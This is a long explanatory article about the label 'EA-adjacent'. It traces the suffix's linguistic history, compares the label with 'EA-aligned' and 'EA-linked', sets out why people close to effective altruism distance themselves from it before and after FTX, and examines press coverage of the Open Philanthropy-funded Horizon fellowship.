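# "EA-adjacent": what the label means, who uses it and what it leaves out

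## What does "EA-adjacent" mean, and how does it differ from "EA-aligned" and "EA-linked"?

"EA-adjacent" describes a person or organisation that is close to effective altruism but outside it, or would prefer to be. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, and a set of ideas, about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good. On the movement's website, *Frequent questions & honest objections* describes EA as both a research field, which tries to work out which problems matter most and how best to solve them, and a practical movement whose members act on the findings. Someone can be interested in the research without joining the movement, or join the movement without being interested in the research, and "adjacent" can describe either position.

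Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace EA to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. But EA had other roots too, and Anthis (2022), in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, describes at least four overlapping communities that converged between 2008 and 2012. These included Ord and MacAskill's circle; the charity evaluator GiveWell and its partner foundation Good Ventures; a utilitarian discussion forum called Felicifia; and the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, together with the discussion site LessWrong. Part of the movement therefore worried about AI from the beginning, but AI became a major cause for the rest only later, particularly among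 "longtermists". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, explains that longtermists put a high priority on protecting future generations from catastrophe.

Much of the money has come from two people, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The grant-maker that directs the giving of their foundation, Good Ventures, began as a partnership between the foundation and GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Long known as Open Philanthropy, it was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that its founders had given over $4 billion so far and that it had supported AI safety since 2015. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the EA community itself among the recipients, along with global health, animals and AI safety. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective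 Altruism, told the news agency AFP that global health and development has for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI has.

Another prominent donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and for a time EA's best-known public figure. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted him of fraud. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA, describes a movement that grew steadily until 2022 and then suffered badly from the collapse. Some people who had used the EA name freely became reluctant to use it.

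### Who is in, and five kinds of tie

EA has no leader, spokesperson or membership roll, so people can only estimate how many effective altruists there are. One of its many institutions, the Centre for Effective Altruism, runs conferences, supports hundreds of local groups and moderates the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, but it does not direct the movement.

The movement's own researchers have asked people to grade their own involvement. *EA Survey 2019 Series* uses five levels of engagement, the highest of which is for people "heavily involved" in the community, such as those who lead a local group or work at an "EA-aligned organization". Examples for the level below include attending an EA Global conference or applying for career coaching. The analysts expected the most engaged people to be the most likely to find the survey and fill it in, and those at the bottom two levels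 to be the least likely. The survey's count is therefore least complete for the people one might call adjacent.

The causes don't clearly show who belongs to the movement either. The blogger ozymandias (2025), in *Effective Altruism*, writes that people usually identify it "by pointing" at three rather different groups: people who fund well-tested health programmes for the global poor, people who campaign for farmed animals, and people who worry that AI will kill everyone. Many people do one of these things without having heard of the other two.

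What an outsider can look for is a tie, meaning a connection to EA that somebody could check. There are five kinds:

- **Belief.** Isabel Dahlgren, in a personal essay, accepts EA's core ideas of prioritisation, impartiality, open truth-seeking and collaboration.
- **Participation.** Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian non-profit, attended EA Global in New York in October 2026.
- **Employment.** Zachary Robinson runs the Centre for Effective Altruism.
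- **Money.** Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
- **Personal relationship.** Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, is the wife of Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee and leading proponent of EA.

A person can easily have one of these five ties without the others. A grantee need not share the funder's philosophy, and a marriage is poor evidence of what either spouse believes. "EA-adjacent" could describe someone with any one of the ties, or with four of them, and a reader cannot tell from the label which ties the speaker means.

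Dahlgren is a good test case because her essay, *On my relation to effective altruism*, describes her position in detail. She recalls thinking of herself as "EA adjacent" from the time she read *The Life You Can Save*, the philosopher Peter Singer's book on giving, in high school. She later went to EA seminars, conferences and retreats. She had not signed the 10% pledge or donated to GiveWell, and she cared mainly about reducing existential risk, which she thought described her interests more accurately than EA as a whole. When she asks herself whether she belongs to the community, she answers "Technically, yes", and then gives several reasons for answering no. Her beliefs and participation place her well inside EA, though her giving does not.

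### Where the suffix came from

The "X-adjacent" construction is older than the effective altruism movement. In *X-adjacent*, the linguist Zwicky (2021) reproduces the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s examples. The earliest is "Metro-adjacent Counties", from a 1949 report on child health in Georgia. In 1981 a Hollywood writer advertised a flat in the *New York Times* as "Beverly Hills adjacent". By 2011 "adjacent" could be figurative, as when a Twitter user called stereotypes "racism adjacent".

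The lexicographer Ben Zimmer thinks the modern use began with estate agents. In *Dialogue*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Zimmer (2015) describes a "Beverly Hills-adjacent" property as one that "isn't actually in Beverly Hills, but close enough". In *extremist-adjacent*, Zimmer (2021) adds a 1989 *Los Angeles Times* article about property advertisements that used the phrase for areas bordering the city. The 1949 counties show that the bare construction existed before these advertisements, so Zimmer's proposal is best read as an account of how it caught on. The proposal fits the later uses well, since the seller concedes that the house is outside the boundary but still hopes to charge for the neighbourhood.

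Zwicky disputes the *OED*'s grammar and argues that "X-adjacent" is a compound adjective, like "sugar-free" or "camera-ready", partly because it takes degrees. A politician, for example, can be "more scandal-adjacent" than a colleague. "EA-adjacent" should also be a matter of degree, with no point at which a person stops being adjacent and is simply in. Zwicky also found the phrase "adult adjacent industry" in a marketing email, applied to a business that was plainly in the sex trade, and took "adjacent" there as a euphemism for direct involvement. Speakers can therefore use the suffix to mean "near but outside" or to avoid saying "inside", and the word is the same in both cases.

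Dictionary.com's entry for *adjacent* has separate senses for supporting a group ("queer-adjacent") and for sharing a group's traits or interests ("nerd-adjacent"). Both definitions include the words "without being a part of it". That condition is harder to apply to EA than to a club or a political party, because people disagree about what being a part of EA means.

### "Rationalist-adjacent" and the communities around EA

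A similar label, "rationalist-adjacent", was in use by 2015. The rationalist community formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* notes that this community shares with EA an interest in careful reasoning and a concern about severe risks from misaligned AI. The LessWrong Wiki's *Rationalist movement* quotes a post of 7 May 2015 from the blog Thing of Things, whose author wrote of the label, "I coined the term". That is the author's own claim, and the term may have appeared before the post.

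The term originally covered people who held few or no rationalist positions but enjoyed the parties and read the blogs. Dahlgren, by contrast, shared the ideas but hesitated over belonging. The Alignment Forum's *Rationalist movement*, a later copy of the same entry, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's 2016 social definition of the community as people who met through reading LessWrong and who befriend, work with and date one another. On that definition, a regular guest at the parties looks very much like a member. Whether the guest is "adjacent" therefore depends on whether one defines the community by shared opinions or by friendships, and the same question arises for EA.

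Later usage has blurred the two labels. doc.surf's *Rationalist community*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, lists "EA-adjacent" with "rationalist-adjacent" and "post-rationalist" as names people use for themselves when they have diverged from typical rationalist beliefs.

Whole communities can be adjacent too. The EA Forum's *Communities adjacent to effective altruism*, a topic entry last edited in April 2022, loosely defines them as groups related "in one way or another" to the EA community. Its possible examples include the rationalists, the forecasting community (people who practise putting probabilities on future events) and progress studies (which examines how scientific and economic progress happens and how to speed it up). The entry's edit history shows that editors later added historical cases, including the Philosophic Radicals, reformers in nineteenth-century Britain, and the Fabians,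 who were gradualist socialists. These movements predate EA by a century or more and can have had no contact with it, so "adjacent" here can only mean that they resemble it.

The entry drew on a question Carey (2021) asked Forum readers in March 2021, *Name for the larger EA+adjacent ecosystem?* Carey wanted a name for the ecosystem around EA, partly to help people in one part of it find the others and partly to help scholars study why such similar movements had arisen at about the same time. Readers proposed "new enlightenment", "EA+" and "PEARL" (progress studies, effective altruism, rationality and longtermism). Some found the grander names immodest, and one suggested "the EA-adjacent ecosystem".

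The more serious problem was deciding what the name would cover. One reader asked why longtermism should count as outside EA. Another replied that it could overlap with EA without being a subset of it, as environmentalism and animal rights do. A third asked why, if progress studies belonged on the list, international development, nuclear security, vegan studies and the philosophy of mind did not. Carey had suggested that the fields shared an enlightenment-style outlook applied to questions that matter over long periods, but many of these other fields would fit that description too. "EA-adjacent" had the advantage that people could use it without agreeing on which fields it covered.

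Carey's title puts "adjacent" next to "EA" about twenty months before FTX failed, so the expression did not begin as a way to escape that scandal, though people may have used it that way later. Its first use is unknown. Dahlgren's recollection may describe an earlier use, but her essay is undated, and people often describe an earlier attitude with a word they learned later.

### Aligned, adjacent, linked

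The labels differ in who uses them as much as in what they mean.

| Label | Who mostly uses it | Of whom | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA-aligned | People inside the movement | Mostly organisations | Shares EA's aims or methods |
| EA-adjacent | People in or near the movement, often of themselves | People, organisations, whole communities | Near EA, without full membership |
| EA-linked, tied to EA | Journalists and critics | Organisations and people, seldom the speaker | Some connection, of an unstated kind |
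| Rationalist-adjacent | People in or near the rationalist community | People, often themselves | Near the rationalists, who overlap with EA |

The clearest attempt to distinguish "EA-adjacent" from "EA-aligned" is in *"EA" is too vague*, a Forum post in which Agarwalla (2023) asks people to stop saying "EA" when they mean a particular part of it. Agarwalla calls an organisation EA-aligned if its leaders identify as EA and associate themselves with the movement, "whether publicly or not", and EA-adjacent if it works in a relevant area but its leaders identify with EA less closely or not at all.

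This distinction is usable, but it depends entirely on how a group's leaders see themselves. Two AI-safety groups could have the same funder, recruit from the same conferences and publish much the same research, yet one would be EA-aligned and the other EA-adjacent because their directors feel differently about the EA label. Outsiders may be unable to tell which is which, since leaders may keep their identification private. A change of director could also move a group from one category to the other, even if its grants and staff stayed the same.

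"EA-aligned" has its own critics inside the movement. One EA Forum contributor counted 440 posts there that used the term and found it odd, since nobody calls a person "feminist-aligned" or "vegan-aligned". The contributor thought people use "aligned" because EA expects its participants to share both standards of evidence and moral values. The term works tolerably for "EA-aligned research" but less well for people. Newcomers became visibly uncomfortable when the contributor asked if they were aligned, and even longtime participants could hear the word as a demand to accept longtermism, donate a fixed share of their income or give up meat. Staff at an organisation unsure of its position might also fear losing donations if it seemed insufficiently aligned.

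As replacements, the contributor proposed "participants in EA" for individuals and "EA-affiliated" for organisations. The first is an improvement because participation refers to things people do, such as giving effectively or choosing a career for its impact, which others can often check. "EA-affiliated" is less convincing. It was meant to let an organisation decide whether to be identified with EA, but affiliation normally suggests an arrangement with a central body, and EA has none that admits affiliates.

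Other people apply the label "EA-linked", so the organisation has no such choice. Scribner, for example, calls Open Philanthropy "EA-linked", which is true but rather mild for a grant-maker that has funded the EA community directly. It would be equally true of a laboratory that had once hired someone who regularly attended EA conferences. Any one of the five ties justifies the label, however slight or old, so a group that objects can seldom show that it is false and can only ask which tie the writer means.

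## Why do people close to effective altruism call themselves only adjacent?

Some people close to the movement were reluctant to call themselves effective altruists even before FTX collapsed. At the 2019 Leaders Forum, a meeting of prominent people in the movement, around half of the participants said they did not identify as effective altruists. Vollmer (2021) mentioned this while setting out doubts about the name in *Some quick notes on "Effective Altruism"*. Six days later, Ngo (2021) asked EA Forum readers, *What are your main reservations about identifying as an effective altruist?*

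The "half" is only an estimate. Replying to Ngo, Vollmer recalled that someone at the meeting had asked for a show of hands from people who accepted some other label, such as "atheist", "feminist" or "utilitarian", but did not identify as effective altruists. Nobody seems to have counted the hands, and Vollmer thought the share might have been closer to 30%. But the question left out anyone who avoids all labels, so even 30% is a lot for a meeting of a movement's leaders. Vollmer also said that the people who raised their hands were not mainly those who cared more about AI safety or rationality than about EA.

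### Reasons people gave before FTX

Many of the people who answered Ngo disliked the term "effective altruist" itself. Michelle Hutchinson, who had been at the meeting, felt uncomfortable saying "I'm an effective altruist", although she clearly was one. She was happy to be called a feminist or a utilitarian, but "effective altruist" sounded self-aggrandising to her, because it is hard to know whether one is acting from altruism and even harder to know whether one is succeeding. David Nash similarly argued that new evidence could show that someone who had called themselves effective had been very ineffective.

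Aaron Gertler, who wrote and edited for the Centre for Effective Altruism, at first objected to the "-ist" in "effective altruist", which he thought suited a political party or a religion. Another reader pointed out that pianists, novelists and feminists have it too. Gertler conceded this and objected to "effective" instead. Anyone who plays the piano is a pianist, but calling someone a great pianist requires a further judgement, and "effective altruist" includes a similar judgement. One reader preferred "aspiring effective altruist", but only in writing, because it was too clunky to say aloud.

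Others wanted to "keep their identity small", an idea from an essay by the investor Paul Graham. They feared that once EA became part of who they were, they would defend it instead of looking for its flaws. One of them felt like a "5/5" member of the community but still avoided the label. Max Daniel was willing to say "an EA" when convenient, but did not want to tie his identity to one of his goals at the expense of the more personal ones.

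Some people objected to how the movement behaved. Habryka, who worked on LessWrong and on grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, thought EA sought prestige and power too eagerly and was therefore hostile to anything that might look bad. Identifying as an EA had made him anxious and averse to risk. He had to distance himself mentally for at least two years before he felt able to have new ideas again, though he remained active in the community throughout. Josh Jacobson disliked how little respect many EAs showed for the work and culture of people outside the movement.

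Some people also made a more philosophical argument, summed up in the slogan "EA is a question, not an ideology". If EA means asking how to do the most good, it has no fixed answer to adhere to, and "effective altruist" is a category mistake. The idea is still current. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) lists the questions: how many people something helps, whether others are already working on it, whether it would happen anyway, and whether it works when tested. The argument is a good reason not to treat EA as a creed, but a weaker reason to deny membership of the movement, which also has conferences, funds and staff. Someone the movement employs belongs to it in an ordinary sense, whatever they think about the answers.

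### The "EA-Adjacent Forum"

On April Fools' Day 2023, the staff of the EA Forum announced that they were renaming it the "EA-Adjacent Forum", which would still be "EA Forum" for short. They explained that they ran a forum about doing the most good and worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, but were not really members of the EA community, with which they had deep disagreements, including over the choice of font and the spelling of "Centre". They said they couldn't credit some of the people who had suggested the change, because those people preferred not to be associated so closely with EA. One reader replied that they were "EA-adjacent-adjacent", and another proposed "aspiring EA-adjacent".

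The joke was about people who work at the centre of the movement but claim to be outside it because they have the kind of disagreements that every member has with every other. A later Forum post seriously made the same observation, that people closer to the core seem less inclined to identify with EA. Its author found this a little worrying. Commenters suggested that newcomers are more enthusiastic, and that small differences matter more as people get closer to one another. One thought it would be worse if influential people felt obliged to use a label they found inaccurate.

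The survey evidence at first seems to contradict this. One edition of the EA Survey from before the FTX collapse separated "identifiers" from "subscribers", who accepted EA's basic ideas but said they could not, "however loosely", be described as effective altruists. Only 10% of the 2,884 people sampled were subscribers, and they were mostly newer and less involved. About 5% of subscribers had taken the Giving What We Can pledge and 7% belonged to a local group, compared with 33% of identifiers in each case.

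But the question set a low bar, as one reader complained at the time. People can admit that others could loosely describe them as effective altruists and still never use the phrase. Hutchinson would presumably have counted as identifying as an effective altruist. So the survey could detect people on the edge, who may say "adjacent" because the fuller label is inaccurate, but not people near the centre, who may say it because they dislike a label they know fits.

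### FTX as an explanation

A 2025 essay, reposted on the EA Forum with its author's warning that it was "incomplete speculation", argues that people began calling themselves "EA adjacent" in reaction to the collapse of FTX in November 2022. It starts with Anthropic executives who had played down their links to EA, and argues that such evasions became common after the collapse. According to the essay, people who would once have happily called themselves EAs wanted a less embarrassing label, although they had not changed their minds about the core ideas or nearly all of the people.

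The essayist doesn't object to people quietly dropping the name, or to their discussing AI safety without mentioning EA. The trouble starts when somebody asks them directly. A person who knows enough to ask about EA probably knows enough to recognise a dodge, so the dodge does more damage than the association would have done. Why, then, do clever people keep doing it? The essay offers four explanations:

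- **Fear of guilt by association.** People born between about 1985 and 2000 went through university when even a loose connection to a known racist or sexist could ruin a reputation, and they now overrate the danger.
- **Poor communications advice.** EAs trust experts, so they hire communications staff, whose cautious wording makes them look frightened.
- **Private definitions.** Someone decides that "EAs" are overconfident utilitarians hungry for influence, and then denies being one. The questioner only meant people who go to EA conferences.
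- **Trauma.** EA's early members saw a student club grow into a global movement with, by the essayist's figures, more than $40 billion behind it, and then saw over half of that vanish in two or three days. They came to believe that everyone blamed them.

The essayist puts most weight on trauma and thinks it made the other three worse. Prominent people reacted badly, and others copied them and later found strategic reasons for doing so. In one of the essay's model answers, the speaker says they were involved in EA for several years, have a lot of sympathy for its core ideas, and see their present work as distinct. This answer is still guarded, but it includes the speaker's past participation and present beliefs, which "EA-adjacent" leaves out.

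The essay is wrong about the label's history, since the show of hands and Carey's question about the "EA+adjacent ecosystem" both came before FTX failed. One commenter on the essay recalled that before 2020 many people working in EA fields in Britain, including the commenter, would not call themselves EA.

The essay is more convincing about how the habit spread. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports a survey of 398 people, conducted in December 2023 and early January 2024, that asked what they had stopped doing. The most common change, reported by 31%, was to stop referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas and projects. Only about 6% had permanently stopped promoting them. People who had left altogether were unlikely to answer, and the 31% includes people who stopped saying "EA" for any reason, even if they never called themselves "adjacent"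 instead.

The motive also seems to have changed. In 2021 Habryka complained that an EA who did something controversial might damage the movement's reputation, which gave people who wanted more freedom to act a reason to keep their distance. After FTX, people wanted distance because they worried that the movement would damage their own reputations.

Trauma is a much harder explanation to test than timing, and it rests partly on the essay's claim that outsiders barely know EA exists. In the discussion under *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025), someone made a similar claim, and Neel Nanda answered that many people in AI and technology had negative associations with the movement, particularly because of Bankman-Fried. If Nanda was right, some of the caution was a reasonable response to hostility. Scribner reported in September 2026 that leading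 voices in the Trump administration had made EA a target, and by then it was no longer plausible that nobody outside was paying attention.

### Other explanations

One commenter on the essay had been involved in EA since 2012 and became "EA adjacent" before FTX because they felt betrayed. They had raised concerns about a popular blogger's politics with staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism and found the response extremely weak. Another reader disputed the facts about the blogger. The commenter replied that this didn't affect the explanation, since people withdraw when they feel let down, whether or not they are right to.

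Moss and colleagues found some support for this. Among respondents who explained their dissatisfaction with EA, 20% said leadership was a very important reason and 13% said FTX was. But betrayal is unlikely to be the main explanation for people who stayed. Average satisfaction in the full EA Surveys was 7.26 out of 10 in 2020 and 7.11 in 2024, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the angriest people may have stopped filling in surveys.

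The same commenter also blamed confusion between EA's factions. They compared telling a stranger that you are an EA to telling someone who has only ever met Mormons that you are a Christian, which a liberal Episcopalian might reasonably hesitate to do. Someone who works on malaria has the same problem when the listener has heard of EA only in connection with AI, and saying "adjacent" avoids a long explanation.

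Another commenter thought people mostly wanted to look impartial. Listeners discount a declared New York Yankees fan's prediction that the Yankees will win the World Series, and they may do the same when a declared EA warns about AI. But a fan who hides his allegiance is still biased. If a person's funding or friendships might affect their judgement, it is more useful for listeners to know about them than to think the person is neutral.

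Some explanations were also specific to AI. One was disagreement over whether anyone should be trying to build artificial general intelligence. Much of EA's AI-safety wing still debates this, while people who work at Anthropic have already taken a side. Another was that more people from EA now work near political and commercial power than in 2018, which gives them tactical reasons not to say all they think. But a third commenter pointed out that tactics would favour using the name if it were popular, so this explanation also depends on EA's bad reputation.

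One commenter said they might call themselves "EA adjacent" but could not be sure why. Perhaps they saw the typical EA as more hardcore, worried about future jobs, wanted the person in front of them to like them, or unconsciously sensed that EA had become low-status. The commenter suspected that people pick the most flattering of these reasons and tell themselves that it was strategy. If so, asking people for their reasons, as Ngo did, will get only part of the answer.

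Some people call themselves EA-adjacent because the label is accurate. One reader of the essay first heard of EA through the FTX scandal, then read Singer and MacAskill, took an introductory course, posted a little on the Forum and began giving 5% of their income to effective charities. This reader, who was in their forties, had serious doubts about utilitarianism, had never been to an EA conference and had no plans to change career. They used the label in earnest and could say which parts of EA it covered and which it didn't, although most uses of it leave that unclear.

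### Does keeping a distance free-ride on the movement?

Some members think the habit is unfair to everyone else, whatever the motive. *On Owning Our EA Affiliation* (Pham, 2024) describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. People who hide a connection to EA avoid some risk of losing a job or not being taken seriously, but EA then gets no credit for the good they do. When something goes wrong, journalists and critics look for connections to EA. The public therefore links EA with the failures and few of the successes, which gives the next person more reason to hide.

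Pham, who organised the EA community in Switzerland full-time, had speakers turn down invitations because of the name, and missed out on a job partly because of an EA affiliation. As a counterexample, Pham describes an AI-governance organisation, funded by Open Philanthropy, that had always been open about its founders' ties to EA. After OpenAI's board failed to remove Sam Altman, an episode that many people linked to EA, the organisation's outside contacts came to it for help in understanding the news. This is encouraging, but it is one organisation's account of its own reputation.

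Ben West made a related argument in the discussion under burner2's post. He said that organisations draw staff and funding from an "EA commons", and that people will put too little into it if those organisations never mention what they got from it. Marcus Abramovitch agreed that individuals' caution was harming the movement, and added, "I'm a proud EA." Lorenzo Buonanno objected that Anthropic, the company under discussion, gave a great deal back through safety research and its founders' promised donations. West accepted the point and reworded his comment, but still thought that people contribute too little to shared goods when they don't know who benefits from them.

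The replies to Pham were more varied. A development economist was happy to use the label "EA" with other economists, who took it to mean an interest in cost-effectiveness. The label would mislead people in the San Francisco Bay Area, who would take it to mean a worry about AI that the economist did not share. Another commenter thought it unjust to ask ordinary members to risk their careers for the mistakes of prominent ones, and odd to call someone who gives away 10% of their income a free rider. Others argued that EA's ideas spread more easily without the brand, or that the brand might be beyond saving, in which case making sacrifices for it would achieve nothing.

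In the 2020 EA Survey, 44% of respondents reported no effect on their reputation among people outside EA, 31% a mixture of good and bad effects, 20% mostly good ones and under 5% mostly bad ones. These answers suggest that being associated with EA did little harm to most people before FTX collapsed, when a good number of leaders were already declining the label. Respondents may have missed some of the harm, though, because, as one commenter noted, people seldom hear about the opportunities they didn't get.

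Pham's argument is strongest against people who conceal their connection to EA and much weaker against those who refuse to identify with it. Pham chose the word "affiliation" to distinguish the two. Several critics were willing to say that EA had influenced them, which is most of what Pham was asking for. People who call themselves "EA-adjacent" fall somewhere between concealing the influence and acknowledging it, because they admit a connection but give the movement little credit for anything in particular.

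An activist who had left EA to campaign for a pause in AI development drew the opposite conclusion from the same unfairness. The activist argued that a small core controls the money and decides what "EA" means, so people who keep having to explain that they are not that sort of EA should give up the name. In the activist's view, those who keep it must accept responsibility for the bad as well as the good. One reader replied that he called himself an effective altruist because he was committed to finding the best way to help others, and did not feel he had to meet the activist's standard.

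### Silence and reclaiming in 2026

The political attacks of autumn 2026 made the name riskier to use again. Olvera, who attended an EA conference in 2017, wrote in October that much of the movement "isn't speaking up" while the administration and the media single it out. Olvera thinks the public is therefore judging EA by a loud minority who expect AI to wipe out humanity. This is roughly what one would expect from Pham's argument, although Olvera is describing an impression and has no count of who has gone quiet. Some of the silent people may not be hiding a connection to EA, since Olvera also reports that many people now enter AI safety because they care about AI and have no particular interest in EA. Many of those doing technical work, Olvera adds, would rather not be called "AI safety" either.

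Others responded to the attacks by openly identifying with EA. After the US Department of War posted that its focus was "Americanism, not effective altruism", Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, defended "the movement I helped to launch". Singer is a famous philosopher with little to lose, and his example may not do much to encourage a junior official in Washington to do the same. At the other extreme, eNCA describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a key figure in EA's early days who now denies any link.

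Masley (2026), in *3 thoughts on effective altruist comms*, wants people to promote EA's ideas openly without vouching for anyone who holds them. He helped to build the EA network in Washington and suspects that many people avoid writing about EA because they fear they will seem to endorse everything done in its name. He points out that someone can explain why markets are useful without asking readers to trust people who call themselves capitalists. He would like to stop describing EA as a community. That would make "adjacent" largely unnecessary, since a person who accepts some of the ideas can say which ones. Ties of work, money and friendship would remain, and Masley, who calls himself "intertwined" with EA communities, doesn't claim otherwise.

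## How do journalists and politicians label people and groups near effective altruism?

Reporters rarely call anyone "EA-adjacent". They usually write that a person or group is "linked to", "tied to", "aligned with" or "affiliated with" effective altruism. An early and detailed example is a Politico investigation from October 2023, when Congress was starting to work out how to regulate AI.

### The Horizon fellowship

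*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Bordelon wrote Open Philanthropy "effectively created in 2022". Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million that year for what became the first group of fellows. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay people to work in government this way.

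Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had one of the fellows working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed that companies should need a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks that policymakers in Washington consult. In 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million for research on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before the center launched in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021.

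Bordelon described Open Philanthropy as "closely aligned with" effective altruism. The phrase fits, since Open Philanthropy had long funded the movement and shared its concern about catastrophic risks. Bordelon also wrote that researchers "affiliated with effective altruism" largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but there is much less support for this label. Bordelon did not name the researchers or explain the affiliation, and reported only that they focused on long-term risks, which shows at most that they shared beliefs with the movement.

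Bordelon used stronger wording for individuals, calling Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, "a well-known effective altruist" and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, "a luminary in the effective altruist community". Both phrases place the men inside the movement, yet Bordelon mentioned no pledge, conference or statement by either of them. The evidence about Alstott was that he had sent a proposal for licensing AI to several members of a network of policy groups, had asked them to keep it off the public internet (RAND explained that it was not yet final), and had testified to the Senate about existential risk. Many people outside EA also favour licensing and worry about extinction. The evidence about Matheny was mainly that he had been CSET's founding director and controlled how RAND spent the two grants. Both descriptions may be accurate, but Bordelon did not give readers enough evidence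 to confirm them.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, EA or leading AI firms. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign-policy experts in Congress through a supposedly independent foundation. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, was more concerned about the fellows' work. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest and thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder had a policy interest.

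Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He also said Horizon now operated independently, but did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said Horizon had started the fellowship as a consultant to the grant-maker, which even then "did not play an active role" in screening, training or placing anyone. Levine called it "misguided" to think that financial interests motivated the funders or their grantees.

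In August 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. That is in some tension with the reply about screening, although Open Philanthropy also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. "Mask" still seems too strong, because Open Philanthropy described the fellowship on its own website and Horizon published its fellows' biographies. Skaggs's request for fuller disclosure was more reasonable, since someone who met a "Horizon fellow" in a Senate office would have had to look up who was paying the fellow.

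Horizon has grown since then. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave the most, $11.8 million, or about 39%. In 2026 Horizon was recruiting fellows for 2027. Their training would begin in January, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Opportunity Desk, a website that lists openings, reported more than 100 other fellows and alumni. Horizon had also started an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place experienced people in executive-branch offices quickly. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) attributes the program to a shortage of government staff who understand AI and cybersecurity.

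Horizon's connection with the movement has continued. EA's own website advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, so the two share a pool of recruits as well as a funder. In 2023 Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also paid for fellows in Congress. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, an undated profile, lists both organizations as recipients of grants from Horizon. They are still evidence that such fellowships are normal in Washington, but they are less independent of Horizon than the comparison suggested.

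### "Linked" as the usual word

Bordelon's headline mentioned billionaires but not EA. The same month, a Naked Capitalism blog post about the report, *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), named EA in its headline and changed the verb to "infiltrates". That verb suggests that the fellows got in under false pretences, but the offices had chosen to host them.

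A week after the Politico report, Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, described Rethink Priorities, a think tank that was funding a new AI-policy institute, as "effective altruism-linked". She explained in the same passage that Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities $2.7 million for work on AI governance. Daniel Colson, who ran a different institute, had recently tried to distance himself from EA, but she cited a 2016 speaker biography showing that he had co-directed a project to start EA student groups at every college. The biography doesn't prove that Colson was still an effective altruist in 2023, but it lets readers compare his account at the time with his past participation.

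In November 2025 Robert Schmad returned to Horizon in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon's grants from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures are enough to justify "linked". Schmad also cited a weaker tie, which is that Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, whose founder, Matheny, "has been described as" a luminary in the EA community. That description comes word for word from Bordelon's Politico report. Bordelon gave little evidence for it, and two years later Schmad used it as evidence about two other people. A better reason to mention CSET, also in Bordelon's report, is that nearly all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy.

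Schmad also connected Horizon to EA through policy. Many effective altruists favour restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and two of Horizon's fellows had worked on export controls. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority for such chips, and his office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it. National-security hawks also want export controls, as Schmad acknowledged, so a fellow's work on them is weak evidence of a tie to EA. A source close to Horizon said that fellows held a wide range of views and some were sceptical of EA's ideas. Horizon had by then placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

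A week later the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* applied "effective altruist-linked" to Open Philanthropy as well. Neither Bordelon nor Matsakis used "EA-adjacent", and the closest phrase in the Examiner's report on Horizon is "tech-adjacent", which describes EA itself. The preference for "linked" makes sense because it lets a reporter avoid deciding whether a person belongs to the movement, while "adjacent" places them outside it.

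### The "Doomer Industrial Complex" and the attacks of 2026

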